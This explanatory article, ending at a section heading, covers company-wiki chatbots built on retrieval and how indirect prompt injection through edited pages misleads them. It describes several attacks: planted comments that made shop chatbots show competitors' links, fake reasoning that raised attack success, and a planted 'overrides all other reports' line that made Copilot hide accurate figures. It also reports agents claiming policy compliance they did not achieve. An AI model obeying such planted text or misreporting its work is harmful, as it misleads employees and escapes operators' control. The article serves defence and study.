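# Wiki-reading Slack bots and the risk of obeying instructions stored in the wiki

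## How a Slack bot answers questions from a company wiki

Many companies keep their internal knowledge in a wiki, a website whose pages the staff write and edit themselves. Atlassian's Confluence is a common choice. Staff also talk in Slack, a chat tool organised into channels, and many of the questions they ask there are already answered in the wiki. A wiki bot is a chatbot that answers questions or takes actions in a chat tool such as Slack, using passages fetched from a company wiki. A large language model (a program trained to continue text) writes its replies.

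A general-purpose model normally hasn't seen a company's internal pages in training. Before the model answers a question, software therefore searches the wiki for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, the text the model works from. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It creates a security problem because anyone who can edit a page the bot searches can put text in the prompt, and the model may treat that text as fact or as an instruction.

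Uber built a well-documented bot of this kind, described in *Genie* (Zhu, Fu and Li, 2024). Uber's staff were asking about 45,000 questions a month in Slack channels and waiting for the engineer on duty to reply, although many of the answers were scattered across the internal wiki and an internal question-and-answer site. The team considered training a model further on Uber's own material, but chose RAG because it didn't need carefully chosen training examples and so could launch sooner. By Uber's own figures, the bot spread to 154 channels and answered over 70,000 questions between September 2023 and October 2024, saving an estimated 13,000 engineering hours, or about 11 minutes a question. Uber also reports a "helpfulness rate" of 48.9%. *Genie* does not define this rate, though users could press one of four buttons running from "resolved" to "not relevant".

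At an invented company with a similar bot, an employee types into Slack, "How do I get access to the staging database?" (Staging is a copy of the live system that engineers use for testing.) The bot fetches five passages from the wiki. Colleagues wrote four of them in good faith, but the other comes from a page that an attacker has edited.

### Splitting and embedding the pages

At Uber, before anyone asks a question, a program fetches the text and address of each wiki page, cuts the text into passages that are stored and retrieved as units, and uses a separate model from OpenAI to compute an embedding for each passage. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, and texts on similar subjects have embeddings that are close together. The passages and their embeddings go into a vector database, which is designed to find the embeddings nearest to a given one. A bot's knowledge base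 is all the pages, files and messages it can search.

The software splits documents into passages fairly crudely. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company, sells the whole pipeline as a service within its Bedrock platform, and AWS's *The leverage of LLM system prompt by Knowledge Bases for Bedrock* follows one question through it using logs from May 2024. The question was "what is django?", and the knowledge base held the code and documentation of Django, a framework for building websites. One retrieved passage starts with a remark about a licence file and ends with a question whose answer must be in another passage. Two others share a sentence, because splitting software commonly repeats a little text on both sides of a cut.

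*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on searching company files, describes this loss of headings and document boundaries as a serious limitation of standard RAG. On a wiki, a banner marking a page as an unreviewed draft may land in one passage and the procedure beneath it in another, so the model may receive the procedure without the warning.

### Ranking the passages

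When an employee sends the bot a direct message or mentions it in a channel, Slack sends the bot's server a message event containing the text and the identities of the sender and channel. Users start Databricks' Slack app, also named Genie but unrelated to Uber's, in the same two ways.

Some bots then rewrite the question before searching. AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation*, in the Bedrock manual, describes a step in which a model turns the user's words into a search query, and an optional step that splits a broad question into several. A message asking how to get staging access and who approves the request could become two searches.

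The software next computes an embedding for the query, using the same embedding model as for the pages, and compares it with the stored ones. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a study of attacks on retrieval systems, describe cosine similarity as the most widely used measure for this. For two embeddings u and v it is

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the two vectors point in more nearly the same direction.

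Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with the question at (3, 4) and one passage at (4, 3). Their dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A second passage at (−4, 3) has a dot product of 0 with the question and scores 0. Doubling the first passage's embedding to (8, 6) leaves its score at 0.96, because only direction counts. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. The model in the Django trace produces 1,024 for each text.

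The software sorts the passages by score and gives the model only the top-K, the K passages most similar to the question. Chang and colleagues set K to 5 in their experiments, and AWS also returns up to five results by default. A developer can ask for more; *Managed RAG with Custom Prompting*, an AWS tutorial for the same service, gives a maximum of 100. The formula has no term for who wrote a passage or whether it is true. The attacker's page in the staging example ranks in the top five for the same reason the legitimate pages do, because it is about staging access.

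Other steps can change the order of the passages. Hybrid search combines the embedding comparison with a search of the raw text, which helps when the question contains an exact string, such as a server name or an error code, that an embedding may not capture precisely. A reranking model can also reorder the passages. AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* describes this as an alternative to the default ranker. A common type of reranking model processes the question and a passage together and scores their relevance. This takes more computation than comparing two existing embeddings, so developers usually run it only on a shortlist. Either step can move a passage ranked eighth by cosine similarity into the top five.

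The search method matters more for some questions than for others. Suresh and colleagues report that on a benchmark of difficult questions from the Stack Exchange websites, BM25, a standard keyword method that gives more weight to rarer words, ranked a correct document first 11.4% of the time, while the best embedding model did so 27.8% of the time. On customer-support questions, which are closer to what a wiki bot receives, answers based on keyword search scored 0.83 for factual accuracy, and answers based on embeddings scored only slightly higher, at 0.85.

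AWS also lets developers filter pages by metadata, such as the date of the last change. A date filter can exclude old procedures, but it would let through a page that an attacker edited yesterday. AWS also offers hierarchical splitting, in which the software matches a small passage to the question and then gives the model the larger section around it, so text that has little to do with the question can enter the prompt.

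The bot described so far searches once and uses what it finds. The documentation of LangChain, a widely used framework for building such software, contrasts this design with an agent, in which the model decides when to search. Suresh and colleagues built an agent for company files. Their model can send up to five versions of a query at a time, look for particular words inside a document it has found, and open the document in windows of 1,800 lines, for up to 15 rounds by default. It ranked a correct document first for 49.6% of the Stack Exchange questions. The paper reports this as a 5.9-fold improvement over a single search, which scored 8.4%, but the underlying company search engine favors speed over accuracy, and the agent scored less than twice as high as the best embedding model. The agent also processed about two and a half times as much text per question. If the employee asking about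 staging used an agent, it could open the attacker's page and read far more of it than the passage that matched.

### Assembling the prompt

Once it has the passages, the software builds a single input for the model. The table below shows a schematic version of the prompt from the staging example. All of its text is invented.

| Part of the prompt | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| System text | Answer staff questions using only the passages supplied. Cite the passage behind each claim. | The team that runs the bot |
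| Retrieved passage 1 | What the staging database contains and how often it is refreshed | A database engineer |
| Retrieved passage 2 | The access procedure: open a ticket, then wait for a manager's approval | The team that owns the database |
| Retrieved passage 3 | A "quick guide" to staging access, with the attacker's changes | An attacker, on a colleague's page |
| Retrieved passage 4 | A checklist for new engineers that mentions staging | A team lead |
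| Retrieved passage 5 | Notes on a past outage of the staging database | The engineer on duty at the time |
| User question | How do I get access to the staging database? | The employee |

Seven pieces of text by several authors arrive as one input. In practice, labels mark the boundaries between them. AWS wraps each search result in numbered tags and places the results inside the system prompt, the part of the input where the bot's operator puts standing instructions. It sends the user's question separately. Bloomberg's engineers made the same choice for an internal assistant that searched wikis, policy manuals and product documentation. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt from the assistant's pilot, in which the documents directly follow the instructions. Passage 3 would therefore appear a few lines below the operator's instructions.

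The model's standing instructions tell it to answer from the passages. The default prompt in AWS's tutorial, written for a 2024 model, tells the model to answer "using only information from the search results". LlamaIndex, another popular framework, has a similar rule in its built-in prompt, quoted in its *Completion Prompts Customization*: "Always answer the query using the provided context information, and not prior knowledge."

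Developers write such rules because a model answering from memory may invent a procedure that the company never had, and tying its answers to the wiki makes this less likely. But the rule also gives the wiki authority. AWS's prompt also warns the model that a user's assertion may be false and must be checked against the search results, but it contains no instruction to doubt the results. If the employee wrote that she thought a manager had to approve the request, and the attacker's passage stated otherwise, the prompt would favor the passage.

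### The reply

The model outputs text, which the software must turn into a reply or an action. In the Django trace, the model returned an answer in two parts, each labelled with the number of the search result it came from. It used only results 3 and 4 of the five, and AWS's service converted the numbers into citations. Uber's bot posts its answer in the Slack channel with the URL of the source page and buttons for asking a follow-up question, marking the issue as resolved or calling in a human. In other designs, the model may output a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as open a URL or edit a ticket.

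Accurate citations let the employee check the answer. In Bloomberg's month-long pilot, 55 users asked about 4,000 questions, and some links in the answers led to pages that did not exist or did not contain the claim. Kabra and colleagues added a check in which a model copies out the relevant passages word for word and a simple program compares each one with the page it cites. The program keeps the whole passage if more than 70% of its five-word sequences also occur on that page. On roughly 500 questions from the pilot, the larger of their two models cited pages outside the search results in 18% of answers with ordinary prompting and in none with the check. The share of answers citing at least one page that experts had marked as a proper source rose from 73% to 93%.

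That makes answers more reliable, but only in a limited way. The program compares the model's copy with the page, so a false sentence copied faithfully from a doctored page will pass, and the employee will get a correct link to the attacker's text. Some designs also leave the source out of the answer. LlamaIndex's built-in prompt forbids the model to refer directly to the context it was given, so the employee may not learn which page the advice came from unless the developer displays the sources separately.

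### Whose permissions the bot uses

The bot needs credentials to search the wiki, and two designs are common. In the first, the bot searches with the permissions of the user who asked, so pages that user can't open don't appear in the results. In the second, the bot uses a single service account, which belongs to the software and often has access to more than most users do. A service account is simpler to run because one index serves everybody, but the developers must find their own way to keep confidential passages out of replies to people who should not see them.

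Uber dealt with the problem by limiting its shared index to sources that were already open to most Uber engineers. Zhu and colleagues also tied the embeddings from each area of the wiki to a particular Slack channel. Microsoft's agent instead keeps the access controls of the existing document search. Okta's *How to Secure RAG Workflows* lists agents with excessive permissions among the main threats to these systems. Its remedies include checking authorisation at retrieval and using token exchange, a protocol that lets the bot exchange the user's credential for one that works on another service. Okta sells identity software, but its advice here is conventional.

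These permissions only control who can read a page. If the employee can open the page the attacker changed, a bot that searches on her behalf can fetch it too.

### Who can edit the pages

The wiki's own settings control who can edit its pages, and Confluence is open by default. Confluence divides a wiki into spaces, typically one for each team or project. According to Atlassian's *Change who can find content and what they can do with it*, anyone with permission to edit in a space can edit any page there that has no restrictions. Authors can limit editing to named people, except on the free plan, but the limit does not apply to pages nested underneath. A team that restricts editing of its main page on database access may therefore leave the pages below it open to editing.

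The roles that administrators assign in a Confluence space determine how many people can edit it. Atlassian's *What are Confluence's roles?* lists four default roles, and the second lowest, Collaborator, lets a person add and edit content. Administrators can give a role to everyone at once through a group named "All Confluence users". Atlassian's *What are user classes?* explains that permissions add up. If that group has the Collaborator role, people who are individually assigned the Viewer role can therefore still edit. A company can set stricter defaults for new spaces, but Atlassian's *Set default access for all new spaces created* describes these as a recommended starting point, which the people running a space may loosen later.

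The attacker in the staging example may therefore need only an ordinary employee's account, their own or a stolen one, with edit rights in the right space. After the edit, they wait for the bot's software to process the page again and for somebody to ask about staging. If the new text is a command meant for the model, the attack is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's instruction is in material the model reads, not in the user's message. Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, a paper on applications that supply language models with text from outside sources.

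## Why a language model may obey text it was only meant to read

Once the attacker's passage about staging access is in the prompt, it can affect the bot in two ways. It might contain a false statement, such as that engineers no longer need a manager's approval, and the bot might treat the page as an authority on facts and repeat it. Or it might contain an instruction, such as to leave the other four passages out of the answer, and the bot might comply, treating whoever wrote the page as entitled to give it orders.

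### Being believed and being obeyed

People usually keep these two kinds of authority apart. If a manager tells a new engineer to use a certain wiki page as the source of truth on staging access, the engineer will believe the page over a colleague's memory, but she won't conclude that anyone who edits it can give her orders. If somebody added a line telling readers to email their passwords to a stranger, she would probably report it.

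The distinction is harder for a model, partly because wikis are full of commands. The second passage in the staging prompt is an instruction to open a ticket and wait for approval. The bot should treat it as a fact about the company's procedure and pass it on to the employee, but the grammar doesn't show who is supposed to act. A bot with access to the ticket system could describe the step or take it, and an instruction to use the page as the source of truth doesn't specify which it should do. A builder who only wanted the bot to believe the page may end up with one that follows commands written by the page's editors.

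A model can obey text it was only meant to read even when there is no attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated email assistant running on a small Microsoft model. The assistant was told to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email, a friendly note about a team-building event, asked for a confirmation, and the model output a tool call to send one. This single example doesn't show how often models do this.

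An outsider can also steer a model without giving it any false facts. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a GPT-5 personal assistant that recommends products. A product's provider could add text to its own listing, but could not change the facts about any product or see the user's private information. The added text instructed the assistant to favor the product, connect it to what the assistant knew about the user and offer help with adopting it. Compared with neutral text, these instructions raised the share of sessions in which the user chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments.

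The users were other language models, so those numbers may not carry over to people. The researchers also did not test how hard it is to get such text past a defence. Still, the assistant had the same product facts in both conditions, and the provider's text changed what it tried to achieve. Wang and colleagues argue that permission to publish something an agent reads does not include authority to direct the agent. Likewise, permission to edit a wiki page about staging access doesn't make a colleague one of the bot's operators.

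### The argument for expecting obedience

The case for expecting a wiki bot to obey a planted instruction (a command that an attacker writes into a page for the model to carry out) has four premises:

1. The operator's instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.
2. The model infers which parts are instructions from role markers, wording and position. It learned this habit in training, and no rule in the software enforces it.
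3. The bot's builder tells the model to rely on the retrieved passages.
4. People with no right to direct the bot can write those passages.

If all four are true, the model may obey a planted instruction, meaning that it produces the answer or tool call the instruction specifies. It doesn't follow that the model always will, or even usually will. How often it obeys depends mostly on how reliable the learned habit is.

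### One sequence of tokens

An engineer might object to the first premise on the grounds that modern chat models don't receive undifferentiated text. The software puts the operator's instructions, the user's messages and tool output in separate blocks, each labelled with a role marker. If the builder sends a wiki passage as tool output, the model receives it labelled as outside material.

The labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the model processes all the text between them with the same machinery. It has to, because retrieval would be pointless if the passages could not influence the reply. Other kinds of software separate instructions from data more firmly. In the 1990s, attackers found that they could type database commands into website forms and have the database run them, an attack known as SQL injection. Programmers can now send the command and the user's text separately,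 so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command. Processors can also mark regions of memory as not executable. Zverev and colleagues cite both precedents and note that no existing model has a dedicated mechanism of this kind.

So the first premise holds, but it doesn't prove that a model must confuse the sources of its text. A person can read a letter that quotes another letter, all in one stream of words, and still keep track of who wrote what, and a model might learn to do the same.

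### How a model separates orders from material

The best objection to the second premise is that the separation, though only a habit, would be enough if it were reliable. AI companies train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above tool output. If a model obeyed planted instructions only once in a million times, few people would care that no rule enforced the separation. Researchers can measure whether models come anywhere near that rate.

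Zverev and colleagues proposed a definition. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction and some data, whose output is a probability distribution over replies. They take a short extra request, called the probe x, and compare the replies when the probe is in the data with the replies when it is in the instruction. For a task s and data d, the separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

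The plus sign joins two pieces of text, D measures how different the two distributions are, and E averages over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would behave identically in both cases and score 0. A model that never acted on requests in its data would normally score high, because it would answer the probe in one case and only process it as data in the other.

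Nobody can compute this exactly, since the number of possible replies is far too large. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear otherwise, and called this word the witness. In one item, the task is to classify a statement about a product launch as positive, negative or neutral, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains "murder", the model has answered the probe. The practical score is

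score = (items where the witness appears only when the probe is in the instruction) / (all items where the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction)

Suppose a model produces the witness in 80 of 100 items when the probe is in the instruction. In 60 of those 80, it also produces the witness when the probe is in the data. It doesn't in the other 20 of those 80, so its score is 20/80, or 25%.

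On 9,160 such items, nine models from 2024 or earlier scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Even the best model answered more than a quarter of the probes it should have treated as data. Bigger models were no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, perhaps because a more capable model can do the task and answer the probe in the same reply. Further training raised the seven open models' average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it made them worse at following legitimate instructions. They answered 50.0% of the probes placed in the instruction, where they were supposed to answer them, down from 67.8% before the training.

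These scores probably overstate the problem in one respect. The researchers put the data in the user's message, and companies train models to do what users ask, so it was understandable for a model to answer a question there. Many wiki bots instead put data where instructions belong. AWS's service, for example, puts the search results in the system prompt, which Zverev and colleagues reserved for instructions.

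*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this placement matters in chatbots on public websites. The researchers examined 17 plugins, add-ons that let a website's owner install a chatbot without building one, and found them on 10,417 websites. Fifteen of the plugins fetch text from the site's pages and give it to the model without separating the owner's text from customers' reviews. Seven insert it as system text, four as the assistant's earlier words, three as a message from the user and only one as tool output. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers had to infer how the text was inserted by questioning the chatbot, so a few of these classifications could be wrong.

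The researchers then built their own simulated shop chatbot from 35 product pages of a water-bottle company. They planted a comment on a product page and had an innocent customer ask about the product. The attack succeeded if the chatbot searched the web for a competitor's bottles and showed the customer the links. They ran each combination of settings ten times on 11 models. The table gives the average number of successes out of ten when no tags surrounded the retrieved text. It covers the five OpenAI models, the only ones that accepted every placement.

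| Where the retrieved text goes | Plugins that do this | Successes with a basic system prompt | Successes with a stricter system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the end of the system prompt | 7, counting both system placements | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Separate system message | (included above) | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Assistant message | 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| User message | 3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Tool output | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

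The most informative comparison is between a separate system message and tool output, because both put the text right after the customer's question. Changing the role from system to tool cut the average from 3.8 to 0.8. Some models showed bigger differences. With the basic prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini fell for the comment in all ten runs when the text was at the end of the system prompt and in none when it was tool output. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell for it in nine runs and one run, respectively. Ten runs is a small sample, and the researchers tested only one attack goal, using the most effective of five wordings. But the effect is large, and it suggests that builders who put wiki passages in the system prompt give up some of the protection provided by the model's training.

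That protection is incomplete even when the builder uses the right label. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the comment in five of ten runs when the comment arrived as tool output, so something other than the label must be influencing the model.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggest that it is mostly style. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each copy. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe (unrelated to the probes in Zverev and colleagues' test), to predict the role from that activity. Because the text was the same in every copy, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. For each token, it gives the probability that the model represents the token as the user's words, which the paper calls "Userness",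 and a similar probability for every other role.

The researchers wrapped user-written text from 200 real conversations in the markers for tool output, then applied these classifiers on four open models. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of tool output never exceeded 20%. Userness should have dropped to about zero if the markers alone determined how the models represented the text. Instead, the models' internal representation of a user's request still resembled user text when the request was in a tool result.

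To see whether this affects behaviour, the researchers hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They kept the command the same and wrote 212 versions of the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Only 24% of the versions said that the user had written the command, but they made up all of the top 5% by Userness. An attacker could therefore get much of the effect of a role marker by claiming the role in plain words.

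The model also represented tokens less strongly as system text the further they were from the start of the prompt, and inserting genuine system markers later on made no difference. Wiki passages a few lines below the operator's instructions may therefore look more like system text than the same passages would at the end of a long conversation.

These results seem at first to conflict with the plugin study, where changing the role label made a big difference. I think the label probably influences the model's behaviour but doesn't fully determine it.

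The two studies also used different models. Ye and colleagues could apply their classifiers only to open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while the plugin study tested commercial ones. The link between Userness and success is a correlation, so a framing that raises Userness might also make the command more persuasive in some other way. However, the link remained when the researchers compared framings that claimed the same role.

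This paper also contains the strongest evidence for the objection. In a separate test of 100 attacks per model, ordinary planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except the smallest, where they succeeded 26% of the time. When the researchers added fake reasoning in the style of the reasoning the models produce before answering, success rose to between 56% and 70%. In a related test with harmful chat requests, rewording the fake reasoning so that it no longer sounded like the model's own, while keeping the argument, cut success from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text came from. If so, the low success rate of known attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail. The models in these attack tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

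### The instruction to rely on the wiki

Builders commonly restrict a bot's answers to the text it retrieves. The default prompts from AWS and LlamaIndex do this, and Kaya and colleagues found similar instructions on live websites. They used a flaw in the most popular plugin to extract the system prompts of 219 chatbots, and 97% of the prompts included an instruction to decline questions outside the chatbot's intended scope. For example, if the supplied information did not contain the answer, the chatbot was to reply that it wasn't sure.

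Such a rule arguably only makes the passages authoritative about facts, and a builder can make this explicit by adding a sentence that tells the model never to follow instructions in them. This warning is easy to add and worth including, but its effect depends heavily on the model. When Zverev and colleagues tried prompts of this kind, GPT-4's separation score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%. GPT-4 still answered hundreds of probes in the data, however, and it may have had an advantage because it had helped to generate the test items. Llama-3 only went from 30.8% to 49.8%, and one of Google's Gemma models did not improve at all. In the plugin study, stricter system prompts reduced the success of planted comments by 20 to 40%.

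A second objection is that the argument doesn't need the premise that the bot is told to rely on retrieved text. Nobody told the models in Zverev and colleagues' test to rely on the data, and the agent in Ye and colleagues' test only had to summarise a web page, yet both sets of models obeyed embedded requests. This objection seems right. None of these experiments varied the instruction to rely on retrieved text by itself, so they can't show how much it adds to the risk of obedience. The instruction more clearly affects the remedy, because an operator can't tell a bot to distrust everything in the wiki and also to answer only from the wiki, and some employees will want the bot to follow a procedure that it finds there.

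### Who else can write the text

The fourth premise looks weakest for a company wiki, because strangers can't log in and most colleagues aren't attackers. On public websites, it is plainly true. Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops at random from those using the most popular chatbot plugin and asked the chatbots about customers' complaints. In 13 shops, the chatbot gave details from customers' reviews, so anybody able to post a review there could add text to the model's input. Most of the plugins also left the retrieved text out of the logs they showed to the website's owner, so the owner would have had trouble finding out why the chatbot was misbehaving.

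Workplace assistants can also be open to attack by strangers if they search more than the wiki. Fortune (2025) reported that Aim Security had found a flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's files and messages. An attacker could trigger the flaw by emailing an employee, who didn't have to click on anything.

Ordinary employees can often edit a company's wiki, but in most companies not everyone who can edit a page should also be able to direct a bot that searches only the wiki. If only a few trusted people can edit the pages the bot searches, and nobody else's text gets in by another route, this argument no longer applies, even if the model tends to obey text it reads.

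### Pages that claim to outrank other pages

An attacker who can edit a page may add a sentence stating that the page takes precedence over all others. This mixes the two kinds of authority, because it combines a factual claim that this page is correct and the others are out of date with an implied order to ignore them. A careful person would give the sentence little weight, because anyone can write it on any page.

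RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ConfusedPilot*. They invented a company in which a sales manager writes an accurate report on jacket sales and a dishonest saleswoman shares a false one with much lower figures. A director then asks Copilot how sales are going. The attack failed when it relied on the false figures alone. Copilot presented and linked to both reports, so the director could see that they conflicted.

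The saleswoman then added a sentence claiming that her report overrode all others and that Copilot should not cite them. Copilot now gave only the false figures and didn't mention the accurate report. The sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of the document. When she added a request not to cite the false report for privacy reasons, the link to it disappeared too. When she labelled her report confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, even though the accurate report was still available. She had no special access to Copilot in any of these cases and only needed to share a document with the director.

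Copilot kept using the document briefly after it was deleted, because it was searching a stored copy of the files that it updated periodically. The false figures kept appearing for about 42 seconds after the researchers deleted the document, and for about 74 seconds if they removed only the figures. Accurate text kept appearing for up to about three minutes. If the director pastes an answer he got during this delay into a report of his own, Copilot may retrieve the false figures from that report much later.

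The paper shows that these attacks could work on a commercial product, but it doesn't report how often they succeed. The researchers repeated the same question until the answer changed and recorded how long that took. They couldn't look inside Copilot, so their explanation that the model failed to distinguish the document's text from instructions is an inference. That explanation fits Ye and colleagues' later finding that models respond to plain statements about who wrote a piece of text.

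Companies have since used self-declared authority for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found businesses hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens an AI assistant with a prompt to remember the business as a trusted source. This text reaches the assistant's memory through a link rather than a search of company files, but it relies on the same weakness because the business is vouching for itself.

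Microsoft also lets companies assign authority from outside the document. In May 2026, it announced Authoritative Sites, a feature that lets administrators mark sites in SharePoint, its file-sharing system for companies, as trusted, so that Copilot gives priority to their content (Microsoft, 2026). *SharePoint Online Gets Authoritative Sites* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes the mark as a clear instruction to Copilot to use that content whenever possible. According to Microsoft's documentation, only people with certain administrator roles can apply it, so a saleswoman with a false report could not mark her own site.

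This mark is a better basis for trust than a sentence in the document, but it only concerns which source Copilot should prefer on matters of fact, not whether Copilot should follow instructions in that source. It is unclear whether the sentences that worked in 2024 would still work today. The mark also applies to a whole site without changing who can edit its pages, so Copilot will now give priority to changes made by anyone who already had edit access.

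## Planted commands, planted facts and legitimate instructions

The simplest policy is that the bot must never obey text it retrieves from the wiki, trusted or not. It may describe an instruction to an employee but not carry it out. The models in the experiments above did not follow such a rule reliably. Even a bot that followed it perfectly could cause trouble, because a page can be dangerous without containing a command, and the bot is supposed to follow some of the commands it finds.

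A stored instruction is any text in the knowledge base that tells a reader to do something, whether its author is honest or malicious. Suppose that, besides answering questions, the bot from the staging example can now send emails and add employees to the group of accounts with database access. The table gives six invented versions of the page the bot retrieves.

| What the page contains | What the bot should do | Does the rule give the right result? |
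|---|---|---|
| A correct procedure, plus hidden text ordering the bot to leave other pages out of its answer | Give the procedure, ignore the order and alert the page's owner | Yes |
| A normal-looking procedure that gives the attacker's email address as the place to send approval requests | Check the address against other pages and tell the employee about any conflict | No, because the page contains no command to the bot |
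| An honest runbook (a set of step-by-step operating instructions) for this bot: confirm the manager's approval, then add the employee to the access group | Follow the steps | No, because the bot can't do its job |
| An honest runbook that is two years old and names a group that now also has access to the live database | Find out whether the page is current before using or repeating it | Only in part: the bot won't add anyone to the group, but it may tell the employee to join it |
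| Honest instructions for a different bot, which wipes and reloads the staging database every Sunday | Use the page to explain the schedule, and leave the database alone | Yes |
| A security-training page that quotes a planted instruction | Explain or quote the example without carrying it out | Yes |

Only the hidden command is a malicious stored instruction in the full sense. The training page might contain the same sentence because the security team copied it there to warn staff. A filter that deleted every passage containing the sentence would stop the attack, but it would also leave the bot unable to tell employees what such attacks look like. The rule avoids this problem because the bot doesn't carry out the sentence in either case, so it doesn't have to work out whether the sentence is malicious.

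The page for the other bot shows that a legitimate instruction can also do damage. If an employee asked on a Tuesday how often the staging data is refreshed and the wiki bot responded by wiping the database, engineers could lose their work even though nobody attacked the company.

The false address gets past the rule even if the bot sends the email itself. The employee asks the bot to request approval and the page only supplies the address, so the bot obeys nobody except its user. The request still goes to the attacker, who can reply with a fake login form.

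### Following a runbook on purpose

The table suggests that the rule breaks bots whose job is to follow written procedures, but it breaks only those that look their procedures up. These are also the bots for which a wiki is most useful. If the builder instead copies the access runbook into the system prompt, or writes its steps as ordinary code, it is no longer retrieved text and the bot can follow it. This is probably the best choice for a bot with three fixed procedures, but a company with several hundred runbooks would have to keep two copies of each one up to date.

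Another reply is that when an employee tells a bot to carry out the steps on a particular runbook page, the bot is obeying her rather than the page, and she has given the page some of her authority.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes this approach. OpenAI describes its core as a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply. OpenAI's own rules come first, usually followed by instructions from the developer (here, the team running the bot) and then the user. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default, but an instruction from someone with authority can give them some.

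The delegation can be implicit. When a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects it to follow the project's README file, which usually explains how to work on the code. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow. It should ignore those clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently.

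In one of the Spec's examples, a shop's developer gives the model a customer's quoted preferences and tells it to use them only for style. The preferences include a polite closing phrase and an instruction to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should add the phrase and refuse free shipping, which the developer has forbidden. A model that never obeyed quoted text would omit the phrase, which OpenAI counts as an error. The example also shows that users can't delegate authority they don't have. An employee who isn't allowed to approve her own access to staging doesn't gain that power by telling the bot to follow a page that grants it.

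In another example, close to the staging case, a user tells the model to follow the IT department's instructions on a named page of the internal wiki, but an attacker has added orders to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should point out that these steps contradict normal security practice and ask the user to confirm them before doing anything.

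The model can catch this attack because its commands are conspicuous. A planted fact, such as a false approval address or a slightly wrong group name, doesn't contradict any general security practice, so the model would have little reason to stop. Asking the employee to confirm also has limited value when she pointed the bot to the page because she trusted it, and she may not know the correct procedure either.

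A user who delegates authority to a page also delegates it to whoever edits the page next. The employee may be thinking of the database team when she names the runbook, but if the wiki has open editing, she has given the same authority to everyone who can change it. OpenAI's list of situations that call for special care includes a web page that an adversary has corrupted since the user last checked it.

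The risk is greater when nobody has named a page. A builder who tells the bot to follow whatever runbooks it finds has delegated authority to everyone who can get a page into the search results. An employee who asks how to get staging access only wants an answer and didn't choose any of the five passages, so she hasn't delegated any authority. The argument from delegated authority is therefore strongest for a named page with few editors. Builders can reduce the risk further by restricting the bot to approved procedures.

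Developers can also give wiki text authority by accident. Under the Spec, unquoted plain-text instructions in a developer's message have the developer's authority. If a developer pasted wiki passages there without quotation marks or tags, a command in one of them could appear to outrank the employee's request. OpenAI wants the model to infer where the pasted text begins and ends and to treat it as quoted, but it strongly advises developers to mark the text themselves, with a special block for untrusted text or a structured format such as JSON.

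These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update and list no change to delegated authority, although they mention unspecified small changes. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

A bot may follow a runbook incorrectly even when the runbook is legitimate and the bot has permission to follow it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested whether agents follow policy in 65 company environments, each with an expert-written handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The agents had the handbook in their prompts and used tools from six services, and the graders checked for prohibited actions as well as required ones. The best configuration passed 36.2% of trials, and most frontier systems passed fewer than 25%. Agents skipped required checks, let a recent request override the policy, or claimed to have complied when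 they hadn't.

A staging bot with the same faults might add an employee to the access group without confirming the manager's approval, then report that it had followed the runbook. The benchmark's tasks were long and its grading was strict, so a two-step runbook should be easier to follow. But a bot that obeys an attacker too readily may still fail to follow the company's instructions.

### False facts without commands

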